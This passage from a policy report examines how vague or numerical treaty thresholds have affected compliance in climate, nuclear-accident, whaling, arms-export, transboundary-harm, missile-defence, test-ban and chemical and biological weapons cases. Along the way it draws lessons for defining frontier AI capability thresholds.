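In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the amount of uncertainty. Groups that faced a narrow range of possible thresholds often avoided catastrophe, while groups that faced a wider range almost always failed to. Under the 2012 payoffs, the theoretical dividing line is a width of about 16 chips. If the range is narrower than that, contributing an extra €1 chip is worth more than €1 to the player who gives it.

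The experiments tested the effect of uncertainty about where the danger begins, not the effect of treaty wording, so they do not show that treaties need precise thresholds. Writing a number into a treaty does not remove that uncertainty. Even if a group in the uncertain game had adopted a target of exactly 200 chips, each member would still have gained by giving less.

The experiments also left out most of what makes treaty thresholds hard to enforce. The experimenters counted the chips and took €15 from everyone automatically, so nobody had to prove a breach. All the players faced the same costs and the same loss, unlike a coal exporter and a low-lying island. UNEP describes risks that grow with every fraction of a degree, so 1.5°C is not a sharp threshold like the one the players faced. The experiments show that a sharp, known danger can make cooperation worthwhile for each player. They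 give little reason to think that a precise target works when the danger is gradual or when nobody knows where it begins.

### Does vagueness explain the emissions gap?

According to UNEP's figures for 2026, global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as the year before. Countries would have to cut them by 45 per cent by 2035 to follow the lowest overshoot path, but their pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent. The Mail & Guardian reports that current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, full delivery of the pledges to 2.6°C, and delivery of the additional net-zero targets as well to about 2.1°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3–2.5°C with the pledges, so the outlook has worsened.

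If the undefined word "dangerous" were the main reason emissions kept rising, they should have responded once governments replaced it with a numerical temperature goal. Carbon Brief reports that growth did slow, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. But solar and wind power also spread faster in those years than even optimistic forecasts had predicted, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the temperature goal caused. Emissions have not clearly started to fall.

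The difference between 2.8°C and 2.6°C comes from governments whose policies would not deliver their own pledges. Vagueness does not explain this difference well, because most of the pledges are precise. Rajamani's 2024 article cites a UN count in which 94 per cent of the parties with pledges had quantified targets.

Most of the shortfall comes from weak pledges. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist summarising UNEP's report, notes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what their current trends would achieve. These are the shallow promises that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described. The vague phrase "highest possible ambition" lets a government present a weak target as its best effort, but it does not explain why a government would want a weak target.

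Cost and free-riding do explain it. Suppose, with invented figures, that cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, including $10 in that country. The world as a whole benefits, but the country spends $50 to save itself $10. A more precise definition of "dangerous" would not change any of these figures.

The United States escaped its pledge by openly leaving the Paris Agreement, so it did not need a vague clause. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country. UNEP's analysts then replaced the American pledge with a projection of current policies, and the gap between the world's pledges and its policies appeared to narrow. A more exact duty would probably not have kept the United States in, since it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set exact targets.

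Cost and free-riding therefore explain the shortfall better than vagueness does, but they also help explain why the vagueness lasts. In written statements to the ICJ, China and the United States both defended the principle that each country determines its own contribution. Since 2015 the parties have been discussing which features all pledges should share, but in 2018 they postponed the question to 2024, and in 2024 they postponed it to 2026. They disagree about whether any common guidance should constrain what a country may offer. Scientific uncertainty about dangerous warming cannot explain the delay, because the parties already have a temperature goal.

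## Where have states been accused of using undefined terms to avoid their duties?

Governments have been accused of using undefined terms to avoid their duties in disputes over a radioactive cloud, whale hunts, fighter-jet parts and building work along border rivers. The undefined terms gave a government some protection if it would still have had a defence after admitting every fact its accusers alleged. Otherwise, its defence depended on denying the facts, and a better definition would have changed little.

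### Russia and the ruthenium cloud

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) was adopted a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges a state to warn others about an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The Convention lists the facilities and activities it covers, including reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the manufacture of medical isotopes, but it gives no dose, quantity or concentration at which a release becomes significant. The state with the leak therefore judges first whether the release is significant. Any channel for reporting AI incidents, such as the one the United States announced with China in September 2026, would also need a rule about which incidents to report.

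In early October 2017, monitors in almost every European country detected ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission that does not occur naturally. IRSN (2018), the French radiation-safety institute, reported concentrations from a few millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air to about 0.15. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear regulator ASN, puts the highest reading in Romania. The monitors found no other artificial isotopes, which ruled out a reactor accident and left two likely sources, the reprocessing of spent fuel or the production of radioactive sources. ASN added that no country had told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was responsible for the release, "as required by the 1986 convention".

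French investigators suspected an accident somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports that they estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (trillions of becquerels). If a release that large had happened in France, the authorities would have taken measures to protect people nearby. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals.

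Russia denied the leak. The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies Nuclear Incident as Monitors Record Abnormal Radiation Levels* (2017) reports that Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, called the ruthenium natural background radiation. The isotope does not occur in nature, so this cannot be right. Bellona (2017), an environmental group, reported that a senior Mayak official later took "a small step" toward admitting that the ruthenium could have come from his plant, while Rosatom kept denying it. The Russian weather service's own readings also made the denial hard to believe. According to Bellona, one station in the southern Urals recorded 986 times the previous month's level and another 440 times. The weather service said the release was within legal norms and had not endangered anyone's health.

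An international commission of Russian and foreign experts met in Moscow in January 2018 and estimated the total ruthenium release at about 100 terabecquerels, according to a notice archived by BGE, Germany's federal company for radioactive waste disposal. Russia did not accept responsibility. Chemistry World later reported that the French institute's final report traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals and probably to the processing of spent fuel. Russia still denied any leak there and asked for more weather data.

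If the Convention had required notice of any release above 10 terabecquerels, Russia could not have called the release insignificant, because the commission's estimate was ten times that. But Russia could still have denied that anything had leaked, and the Convention gives other states no right to inspect a suspected plant. It would also have been hard to choose what the threshold should measure. Only the operator can measure at the source how much has escaped. Other countries can measure the concentration in their own air, but only after the cloud has arrived, which is too late for an early warning to be much use.

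The wording would also have allowed Russia to admit the leak but argue that it was not significant "for another State". IRSN found that the concentrations in Europe posed no health problem, and WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, said the area that needed protective measures probably extended only several kilometres from the source. The argument would still have been fairly weak, because the duty covers releases that "could be" significant, and an operator can hardly be sure where the wind will take a cloud. A numerical threshold would have ruled out this argument, but Russia's main defence was to deny the leak.

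### Japan's scientific whaling

Japan whaled openly, citing Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention. The article lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions that government "thinks fit", but the convention does not define scientific research. The American Society of International Law's *Australia v. Japan* explains that a government needs no approval from the other parties. It only has to submit its proposed permits early enough for the treaty's Scientific Committee to comment. In 1982 the parties set a precise limit of zero on commercial catches, but the exemption for research remained vague.

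Japan objected to the zero limit but withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began killing Antarctic minke whales under research permits, and it killed more than 6,700 over 18 years, according to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ's summary of its judgment on Japan's whaling. In 2005 Japan started a second programme, JARPA II, which roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales and added two larger species. Its catches soon fell far below the targets.

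| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850 | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in the next several seasons, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | 0 |

Japan argued that its whaling permits fell under the research exemption, so the zero catch limit did not apply to them. It also sold the meat, which the convention allows.

Australia took Japan to the ICJ in 2010 and argued that scientific research must have defined and achievable objectives, use appropriate methods (with killing as a last resort), undergo peer review and avoid harming whale stocks. The Court thought this definition described good research but was not an interpretation of the treaty's words. It declined to write its own definition but held that a government's own perception could not settle whether the killing was for research.

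The judges then asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not have to prove a motive to answer the second question. Officials might have had other reasons for whaling, such as income from the meat, but the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

JARPA II met the first test but not the second. Japan had no studies on whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing, and it gave little justification for its sample sizes. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give it the information it wanted. When catches fell short, Japan kept the same targets while saying that much smaller catches could still produce meaningful results. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could cite only two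 peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives. In March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Japan called off its next Antarctic catch. In 2015 it started a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. That year it also stopped accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, which made a second case like Australia's much harder to bring. In 2019 it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

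For about 27 years, the undefined words let Japan admit every catch and still claim to comply. Defining "scientific research" might not have changed that, because the Court accepted that JARPA II broadly was research and ruled against Japan over the scale of the killing. A cap of, say, ten whales per permit or a rule that the Scientific Committee had to approve each permit would have worked better. But either rule might have driven Japan out of the convention much earlier, since it had opposed the zero limit from the start.

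### "Overriding" risk and British parts for fighter jets

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, has two thresholds for refusing an export. Under Article 6, a state must refuse if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, war crimes or certain other atrocities. If the export passes that test, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk of certain harms, including serious violations of international humanitarian law (the law of war). The state must then consider whether it can reduce those harms, and refuse the export if the risk is "overriding" (SIPRI, 2021).

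The treaty does not define "overriding", and governments read it differently. *Human Rights*, a survey of states' positions on the treaty, records that some wanted exporters to refuse exports whenever there was a "substantial or clear risk" of serious human rights violations. New Zealand has since declared that it treats an overriding risk as a substantial one. Switzerland, which has also declared how it interprets "knowledge" in Article 6, treats a risk as overriding if the harm is more likely than not. Britain thinks the word requires weighing the harm an export might do against the good it might do for peace and security. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, found that most national rules set no clear threshold for refusing an export.

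Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that a buyer will use a shipment of missiles to commit a serious violation. New Zealand's reading would probably require them to refuse the sale, but Switzerland's would not. Britain's would allow the sale even at 70 per cent if they expected a large enough benefit to security.

Britain relied on its reading in September 2024, when it suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. According to the High Court's judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the Foreign Secretary had found a "clear risk" that Israel might use such equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, and he called this "the only conclusion available to him". A clear risk is the threshold for refusing a licence under Britain's own criteria. But the government exempted parts for the F-35 fighter jet unless it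 could identify them as going to Israel. Many of the parts go into a shared pool of spares, from which Israel can draw.

The government argued that it could not stop supplying parts to Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, which would weaken NATO. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued in court that Article 7 prohibits any transfer that is more likely than not to lead to a serious violation. The government answered that the immediate danger to peace from stopping the parts outweighed the uncertain chance that Israel would misuse them. Article 7 gives this reading some support, because it requires exporters to assess whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". But if a government can decide that its own security needs outweigh the risk, the threshold does not limit it much.

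The High Court refused to let the case proceed and did not decide what "overriding" means. Parliament had never made the treaty part of domestic law, and the judges held that decisions about national security and foreign relations belonged to ministers. Al-Haq pointed out that Britain promises in its licensing criteria to respect the treaty, but the judges replied that ministers had taken the F-35 decision outside those criteria, using a power to announce exceptions to Parliament. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2025 (*Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, 2025). GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement by a legal campaign group, stresses that the judges found only that the question was not one for the courts, not that the exemption was compatible with humanitarian law. The exemption still stood as of 29 September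 2026. NEWSru.co.il's *Великобритания расширила запрет на экспорт оружия в Израиль* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that Britain had nearly tripled its restrictions on arms exports to Israel, to more than 80 licences, but still exempted F-35 parts.

This is probably the clearest of the four cases of wording giving cover, because the government admitted a clear risk and still said it was meeting its obligations. But that does not make it evasion, since the government announced the exemption openly and Al-Haq did not challenge the good faith of the officials who assessed Israel's conduct.

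If the treaty had defined "overriding" as "more likely than not" and ruled out balancing, the government would have lost its main argument on Article 7. It would have had to estimate how likely British parts were to end up in an Israeli jet that took part in a violation. It might have argued that the shared pool made this impossible, so the definition would also have needed a rule for parts whose destination is unknown. The exports might still have continued, because ministers had already agreed that the risk met the threshold in their own criteria and had made an exception. A defined threshold would have made a breach harder to deny, but no court would have made them stop.

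### "Significant" harm to a neighbour

Pulp Mills, which the ICJ decided in 2010, concerned two mills that Uruguay authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. Under a 1975 treaty, each country had to inform a joint river commission about planned works, so that the commission could decide, as a first step, whether the works might cause "significant damage" to the other country. The treaty did not define significant damage. Uruguay issued the first environmental authorisations without informing the commission, and argued that the two governments had later agreed to handle the matter differently.

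The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform the commission. But it also found that Argentina had not proved that the one mill that opened had harmed the river, so the mill kept running. The Court added that general international law requires an environmental assessment whenever an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. It left each state to decide what the assessment should contain.

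The vague wording did not help Uruguay much, because the treaty had assigned the first decision to a commission and Uruguay had bypassed it. A numerical threshold for "significant" would not have helped the commission assess a project that Uruguay had not told it about.

Costa Rica and Nicaragua argued more directly about the undefined term. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, and Costa Rica had built a road along its own bank. Quimbee's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, a summary for law students, notes that more than 100 kilometres of the road ran within 100 metres of the river. Each government accused the other of failing to carry out an environmental assessment. Costa Rica said it had assessed the road before building it and found that the only real risk was a fairly small amount of sediment.

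In December 2015 the ICJ accepted Nicaragua's defence and rejected Costa Rica's. In its press release on the two cases, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the Court announced that Nicaragua's dredging had breached no environmental obligation, while Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road. According to ASIL, the Court found that the dredging was too limited to create a risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua owed neither an assessment nor a warning, but that the road did create such a risk. In his *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, Judge John Dugard agreed with the Court that neither country had proved that its neighbour's work had actually caused significant harm.

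The Court set no figure for "significant", but it ruled that a state must find out whether a project carries a risk of significant harm before going ahead (ICJ, 2015). It found no evidence that Costa Rica had done this before building the road. A government therefore can't avoid the duty by not checking for the risk, as the upstream government with the chemical plant might have hoped to do. But the ruling came about five years after Costa Rica started building, and the Court did not order it to remove the road.

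A list of projects that require assessment would have settled the dispute over the mill more easily than the one over the road. An appendix to the Espoo Convention, which binds none of these four countries, lists pulp plants that make at least 200 tonnes a day. The Uruguayan mill could make about a million tonnes a year, nearly 14 times that rate. If every listed project had automatically required assessment, Uruguay could not have disputed that the duty covered the mill. The list also includes motorways and express roads, but it probably wouldn't cover a gravel road like Costa Rica's, however close it ran to the river. The vague word worked better than the list for the road because it let the judges consider the location.

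Neighbouring countries could easily see the mill, the dredging and the road. There is usually no court case when officials privately decide that a discharge is too small to matter, and none when a government sets a low threshold for "significant" and warns its neighbours about everything. So we can't use court cases to determine how often states use the word to avoid a duty.

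## How have arms control treaties defined forbidden capabilities?

Most of the thresholds so far were levels of harm, such as damage to a river. Some arms control treaties instead restrict what a weapon can do, which is closer to what frontier AI proposals would restrict.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. They feared that if one side built a strong defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Some of the limits were numbers. Each country could defend two sites (later one), with at most 100 interceptor missiles per site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

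The United States and the Soviet Union both had air defences against bombers, and either could have quietly upgraded them to stop missiles. Article VI of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty therefore forbade both countries to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", or to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither "strategic ballistic missiles" nor "in an ABM mode".

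For the first phrase, the negotiators relied on a companion agreement about offensive weapons. That agreement covered land-based missiles with a range of at least 5,500 kilometres. It also covered a Soviet submarine missile that could fly only 1,400 kilometres, since a submarine can sail close to its target.

The second phrase caused trouble sooner. The United States often questioned Soviet compliance, and Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, writes that most of the problems fell into "gray" areas. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Soviets in *Soviet SALT Cheating* of repeatedly testing anti-aircraft missiles in an ABM mode at altitudes above 100,000 feet, or about 30 kilometres. But under the Pentagon's own rule of thumb, an American test needed a closer look only if it intercepted its target above 40 kilometres or the target flew faster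 than 2 kilometres a second. An American test at 35 kilometres against a slow target would not have prompted a review, so the altitude Heritage cited proved little by itself.

In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of testing in an ABM mode through the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled disputes under the treaty. Their *Agreed Statement* lists specific events that meet the definition. For instance, a radar meets it by tracking a strategic missile in flight and guiding an interceptor towards the missile, whether or not the interceptor hits. But a practice target counts as a strategic missile if its path has "the characteristics of the flight trajectory of a strategic ballistic missile", and the statement gives no speed, range or altitude for 

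those characteristics. If a radar's role was ambiguous, the two governments had to settle the matter "on a mutually acceptable basis", so either could block a finding against itself.

The United States and the Soviet Union later avoided some arguments over what air-defence radars had been tracking by agreeing to keep them off during certain tests. The Standing Consultative Commission (1985) agreed that neither side would operate air defences at a test range while strategic missiles were arriving or ABM interceptors were taking off there.

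A larger dispute began in 1985, when the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defences in space, announced a "broad" interpretation of the treaty. Under this interpretation, it could develop and test systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers, until the parties agreed on specific limits. The "narrow" interpretation, which prohibited such tests, eventually won. Podvig attributes this more to the US Senate than to Soviet protests, because senators objected to a president reinterpreting a treaty without their consent. The treaty had no decision-maker of its own, and a domestic institution had again filled that role.

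### Putting numbers on a capability

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles, and the United States became more interested in "theatre" defences, which protect a region against shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit theatre defences unless they could counter strategic missiles. But China already had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, two and a half times the range of the old Soviet submarine missile. A defence that could stop the Chinese missile might therefore count as a forbidden defence against strategic ones. In 1993 a Pentagon review found that testing THAAD, the Army's new theatre defence system, would not comply with the treaty as officials then understood it.

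The United States asked Russia to negotiate a dividing line, which diplomats called "demarcation". It proposed to count only demonstrated ability, so an interceptor would fall under the treaty only if it had destroyed a target flying faster than 5 kilometres a second, compared with at least 7 for strategic missiles. Russia replied that an interceptor might be able to stop strategic missiles even if it had never been tested against one, and wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed. Anyone writing a capability threshold for AI must also choose between what a model has done in evaluations and what it could do if someone tried harder.

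Each government preferred limits that suited its interests. Russia's proposed interceptor speed limit of 3 kilometres a second would have allowed THAAD, which reportedly flew at about 2.8, but blocked two designs the US Navy was considering, with speeds of 4 to 4.8.

| | Interceptor speed | Target speed | Target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US proposal | No limit | 5 km/s | No limit |
| Russian proposal | 3 km/s | 3 km/s | 3,500 km |
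| 1997 rule for slower interceptors | 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 3,500 km |
| 1997 rule for faster interceptors | No limit | 5 km/s | 3,500 km |

While the talks continued, the United States unilaterally declared THAAD compliant in January 1995, reversing its own 1993 finding, and first tested the system that April. The timing of the reversal is evidence against American good faith, but the United States acted openly, and the old 1,400-kilometre figure no longer separated strategic missiles from theatre ones. Podvig adds that taking part in the negotiations weakened Russia's position. If Russia had stayed out, it could have filed a formal complaint about the test, but as a participant it could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

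The two countries signed the demarcation agreements in September 1997, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) created a safe harbour, under which the parties would treat an interceptor as having no forbidden capability if it never exceeded 3 kilometres a second in testing and its targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Speed was a proxy for the ability to stop a nuclear attack, much as training compute would be a proxy for what an AI model can do.

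The drafters also specified that speeds are measured relative to the Earth's surface, which matters because the Earth rotates. At the latitude of the American test range in New Mexico, the ground moves east at about 0.4 kilometres a second. An interceptor flying east at 2.8 kilometres a second over the ground would be moving at about 3.2 in a frame that did not rotate with the Earth, and would lose its safe harbour. The drafters closed another loophole by agreeing that a missile tested even once against a ballistic target would count as an interceptor in all its launches.

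The rule for faster interceptors, the systems Russia feared most, was much weaker and vaguer. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) limited the targets and banned interceptors based in space, but it did not define when a fast interceptor had a forbidden capability. The parties promised only that their theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's nuclear forces, and they left "realistic" undefined. The Clinton administration held that each country would judge its own systems, while some Russian observers thought both had to agree.

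The demarcation agreements never took effect, for reasons that had little to do with their definitions. They could enter into force only alongside a memorandum naming the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Many Republicans in Congress opposed that memorandum because they wanted the treaty to lapse. President Clinton promised to submit the package to the Senate once Russia's parliament had approved START II, a treaty cutting nuclear weapons. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but said START II could not take effect until the demarcation agreements were ratified. Clinton never submitted them. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the treaty ended six months later.

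### The test ban and the meaning of "explosion"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but does not define an explosion. Rombach (2026) explains in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that the negotiators set no minimum size because a limit of, say, one tonne of TNT would have made every smaller test legal.

The United States instead applies a "zero-yield" standard, which depends on the type of nuclear reaction. It prohibits any self-sustaining supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one, however little energy the reaction releases. It allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, and the United States has carried out 34 of these since 1992.

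Experts disagree about whether everyone accepts this zero-yield standard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* says that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way. But in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggests that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain reactions. An American compliance report quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* attributes the standard only to the testing moratoria of the United States, Britain and France. The negotiators may all have shared an understanding in 1996 that some governments later found inconvenient.

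Zero yield is a precise limit, but nobody can verify it from a distance. The treaty's network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radioactivity sensors can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. A subcritical experiment releases nuclear energy equal to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. The detection threshold is about five trillion times larger, and a state could hide a forbidden test anywhere in between.

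A state can also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Rombach cites estimates that this reduces the apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40. In theory, a 10,000-tonne explosion could look like one of 500 tonnes or less, though it would be hard to dig such a large cavity unnoticed.

### The allegations against China and Russia

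In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior American arms control official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that he also accused China of using decoupling to conceal its testing. He repeated an earlier American finding that Russia had conducted supercritical tests.

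The evidence against China comes from a seismic station in Kazakhstan, which recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 beneath China's Lop Nur test site. The State Department estimates the yield at 10 tons. Rombach calculates that if China decoupled the explosion, meaning it muffled the seismic signal by detonating the device in a large cavity, the true yield would be at least 200 to 400 tons, too much for an ordinary permitted experiment. The station recorded two signals 12 seconds apart, and the second could have come from the cavity collapsing.

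But the evidence is weak. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said its network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test. Lewis found no sign of an explosive test in public seismic data. Rombach calls the evidence inconclusive, though he takes the accusation seriously, partly because China has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. The high estimate also assumes decoupling, which is part of what the United States is trying to prove.

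China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*, the Kremlin's spokesman said neither Russia nor China had conducted "any nuclear tests". Both governments denied the facts, as Russia did over the ruthenium cloud, and China did not defend itself by interpreting "explosion" narrowly. Still, the missing definition makes such denials harder to assess, because a government that doesn't count tiny chain reactions as tests could sincerely say it had conducted none.

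Writing the zero-yield standard into the treaty would remove that excuse, but it would not help anyone detect a small test. On-site inspectors might detect one, but the treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have either not ratified, including China and the United States, or withdrawn their ratification, as Russia did in 2023. In November 2026 Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia. The Biden administration had invited observers from the other four permanent members of the Security Council to the American test site, but China and Russia declined.

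The dispute may now weaken the ban. In February, a State Department official said the United States was ready to test on an "equal basis" (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). If the United States resumed small tests because it believed its rivals were conducting them, an unproven breach would have led to a looser standard for all countries.

The matter was still unresolved in late 2026. On 30 September the American nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). The Turkish news report *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* (Türkiye Gazetesi) describes a large cavity about 300 metres down that imitated decoupling, and adds that Washington had not clearly said whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel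 global* (Comănescu (2026)) reports that in mid-November a Russian envoy urged the nuclear powers to keep their testing moratoria, warned that Russia would respond in proportion to any test, and called it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

A numerical limit can also lead to false accusations. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit was clear, but each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, and an overestimate could make a permitted test look like a violation.

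Seismologists relate the magnitude of an explosion, *m*, to its yield, *Y*, with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *b* is about 0.75 and *a* depends on the rock. The hard rock at the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produced a larger magnitude there. Analysts who used a value of *a* from Nevada overestimated Soviet yields. If *a* is too low by 0.35, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal 150-kiloton test looks like one of about 440 kilotons.

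The Reagan administration declared in 1984 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The negotiators had foreseen part of the problem and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They had also agreed that the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of past tests for calibration. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the treaty stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. The United States would not ratify because it distrusted the yields of Soviet tests, so it did not get the data that would have corrected its estimates.

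To break the deadlock, each side sent scientists to the other's test site in 1988 to measure an explosion with a cable buried near the bomb. A new protocol then gave each side the right to take such measurements at planned tests above 50 kilotons, and the treaty took effect in 1990. By then each country had conducted about 300 more underground tests, according to Rombach. The precise limit gave both sides a quantity they could measure, though it did not prevent the quarrel. Settling the argument over Lop Nur in the same way would require inspectors to have access to the site.

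### Banning a purpose instead of a quantity

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban items by their intended purpose instead of by a list or a number, an approach known as the general-purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly covers every toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. It therefore allows chlorine for cleaning water but bans it as a weapon.

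This wording includes agents invented after the drafters wrote it. In Canfil's terms, it is mostly general rather than vague, though it does not specify how much of an agent a peaceful purpose can justify.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after joining it. Soviet scientists were preparing agents for use in war, which no reasonable reading of the convention allows. A better definition would not have exposed the programme.

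From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia wanted the protocol to define key terms and set threshold quantities for dangerous agents. There was a reasonable case for this. Without a threshold, an inspector who finds two kilograms of anthrax can't tell whether that is too much, and the host can always claim that a vaccine project requires it.

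Many other governments feared that definitions would narrow the ban. If the protocol listed forbidden agents, a state could claim that anything missing from the list was legal, including a new pathogen. A threshold quantity might similarly legalise any stock below it. Quantities are also a poor proxy for danger when the agent can reproduce. A bacterium that divides every half hour doubles 20 times in ten hours, so with enough nutrients one milligram could become about a kilogram in that time. A legitimate vaccine factory might also need far more of an agent than the amount that would worry a weapons inspector.

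A list is less risky if it determines only what states must declare. The chairman's compromise draft of 2001 used a list this way, without changing the ban itself. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that it would not detect cheating and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. The talks collapsed, though definitions were not the main reason.

### Novichok and the chemical lists

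The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with lists. Its three schedules name chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, tested this arrangement because the schedules did not name them when the convention took effect in 1997.

In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, using any toxic chemical to poison people counts as using a chemical weapon, even if the chemical is not on the convention's lists. Russia therefore could not have defended the attack by pointing out that the agent was unlisted.

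Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory making an agent not listed in the treaty's schedules did not have to declare it under those schedules, and inspectors checking for scheduled chemicals had no routine reason to look for it. States still had to declare any chemical weapons they possessed, listed or not, but that depended on their honesty. International inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, which included no Novichoks.

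In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added several groups of Novichok nerve agents to its schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. About ten weeks later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled two of the newly listed groups but was not on the list. The agent may have existed long before the change, so this doesn't prove that anyone designed it to avoid the schedules. But within months of the change, the organisation had found a Novichok that the new entries did not cover, although the convention's general ban did.

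The general-purpose criterion requires evidence of intent and does not cover unintended dangers. Applied to AI, it would prohibit training a model to design pathogens, but not training a general-purpose model that turned out to be able to design them.

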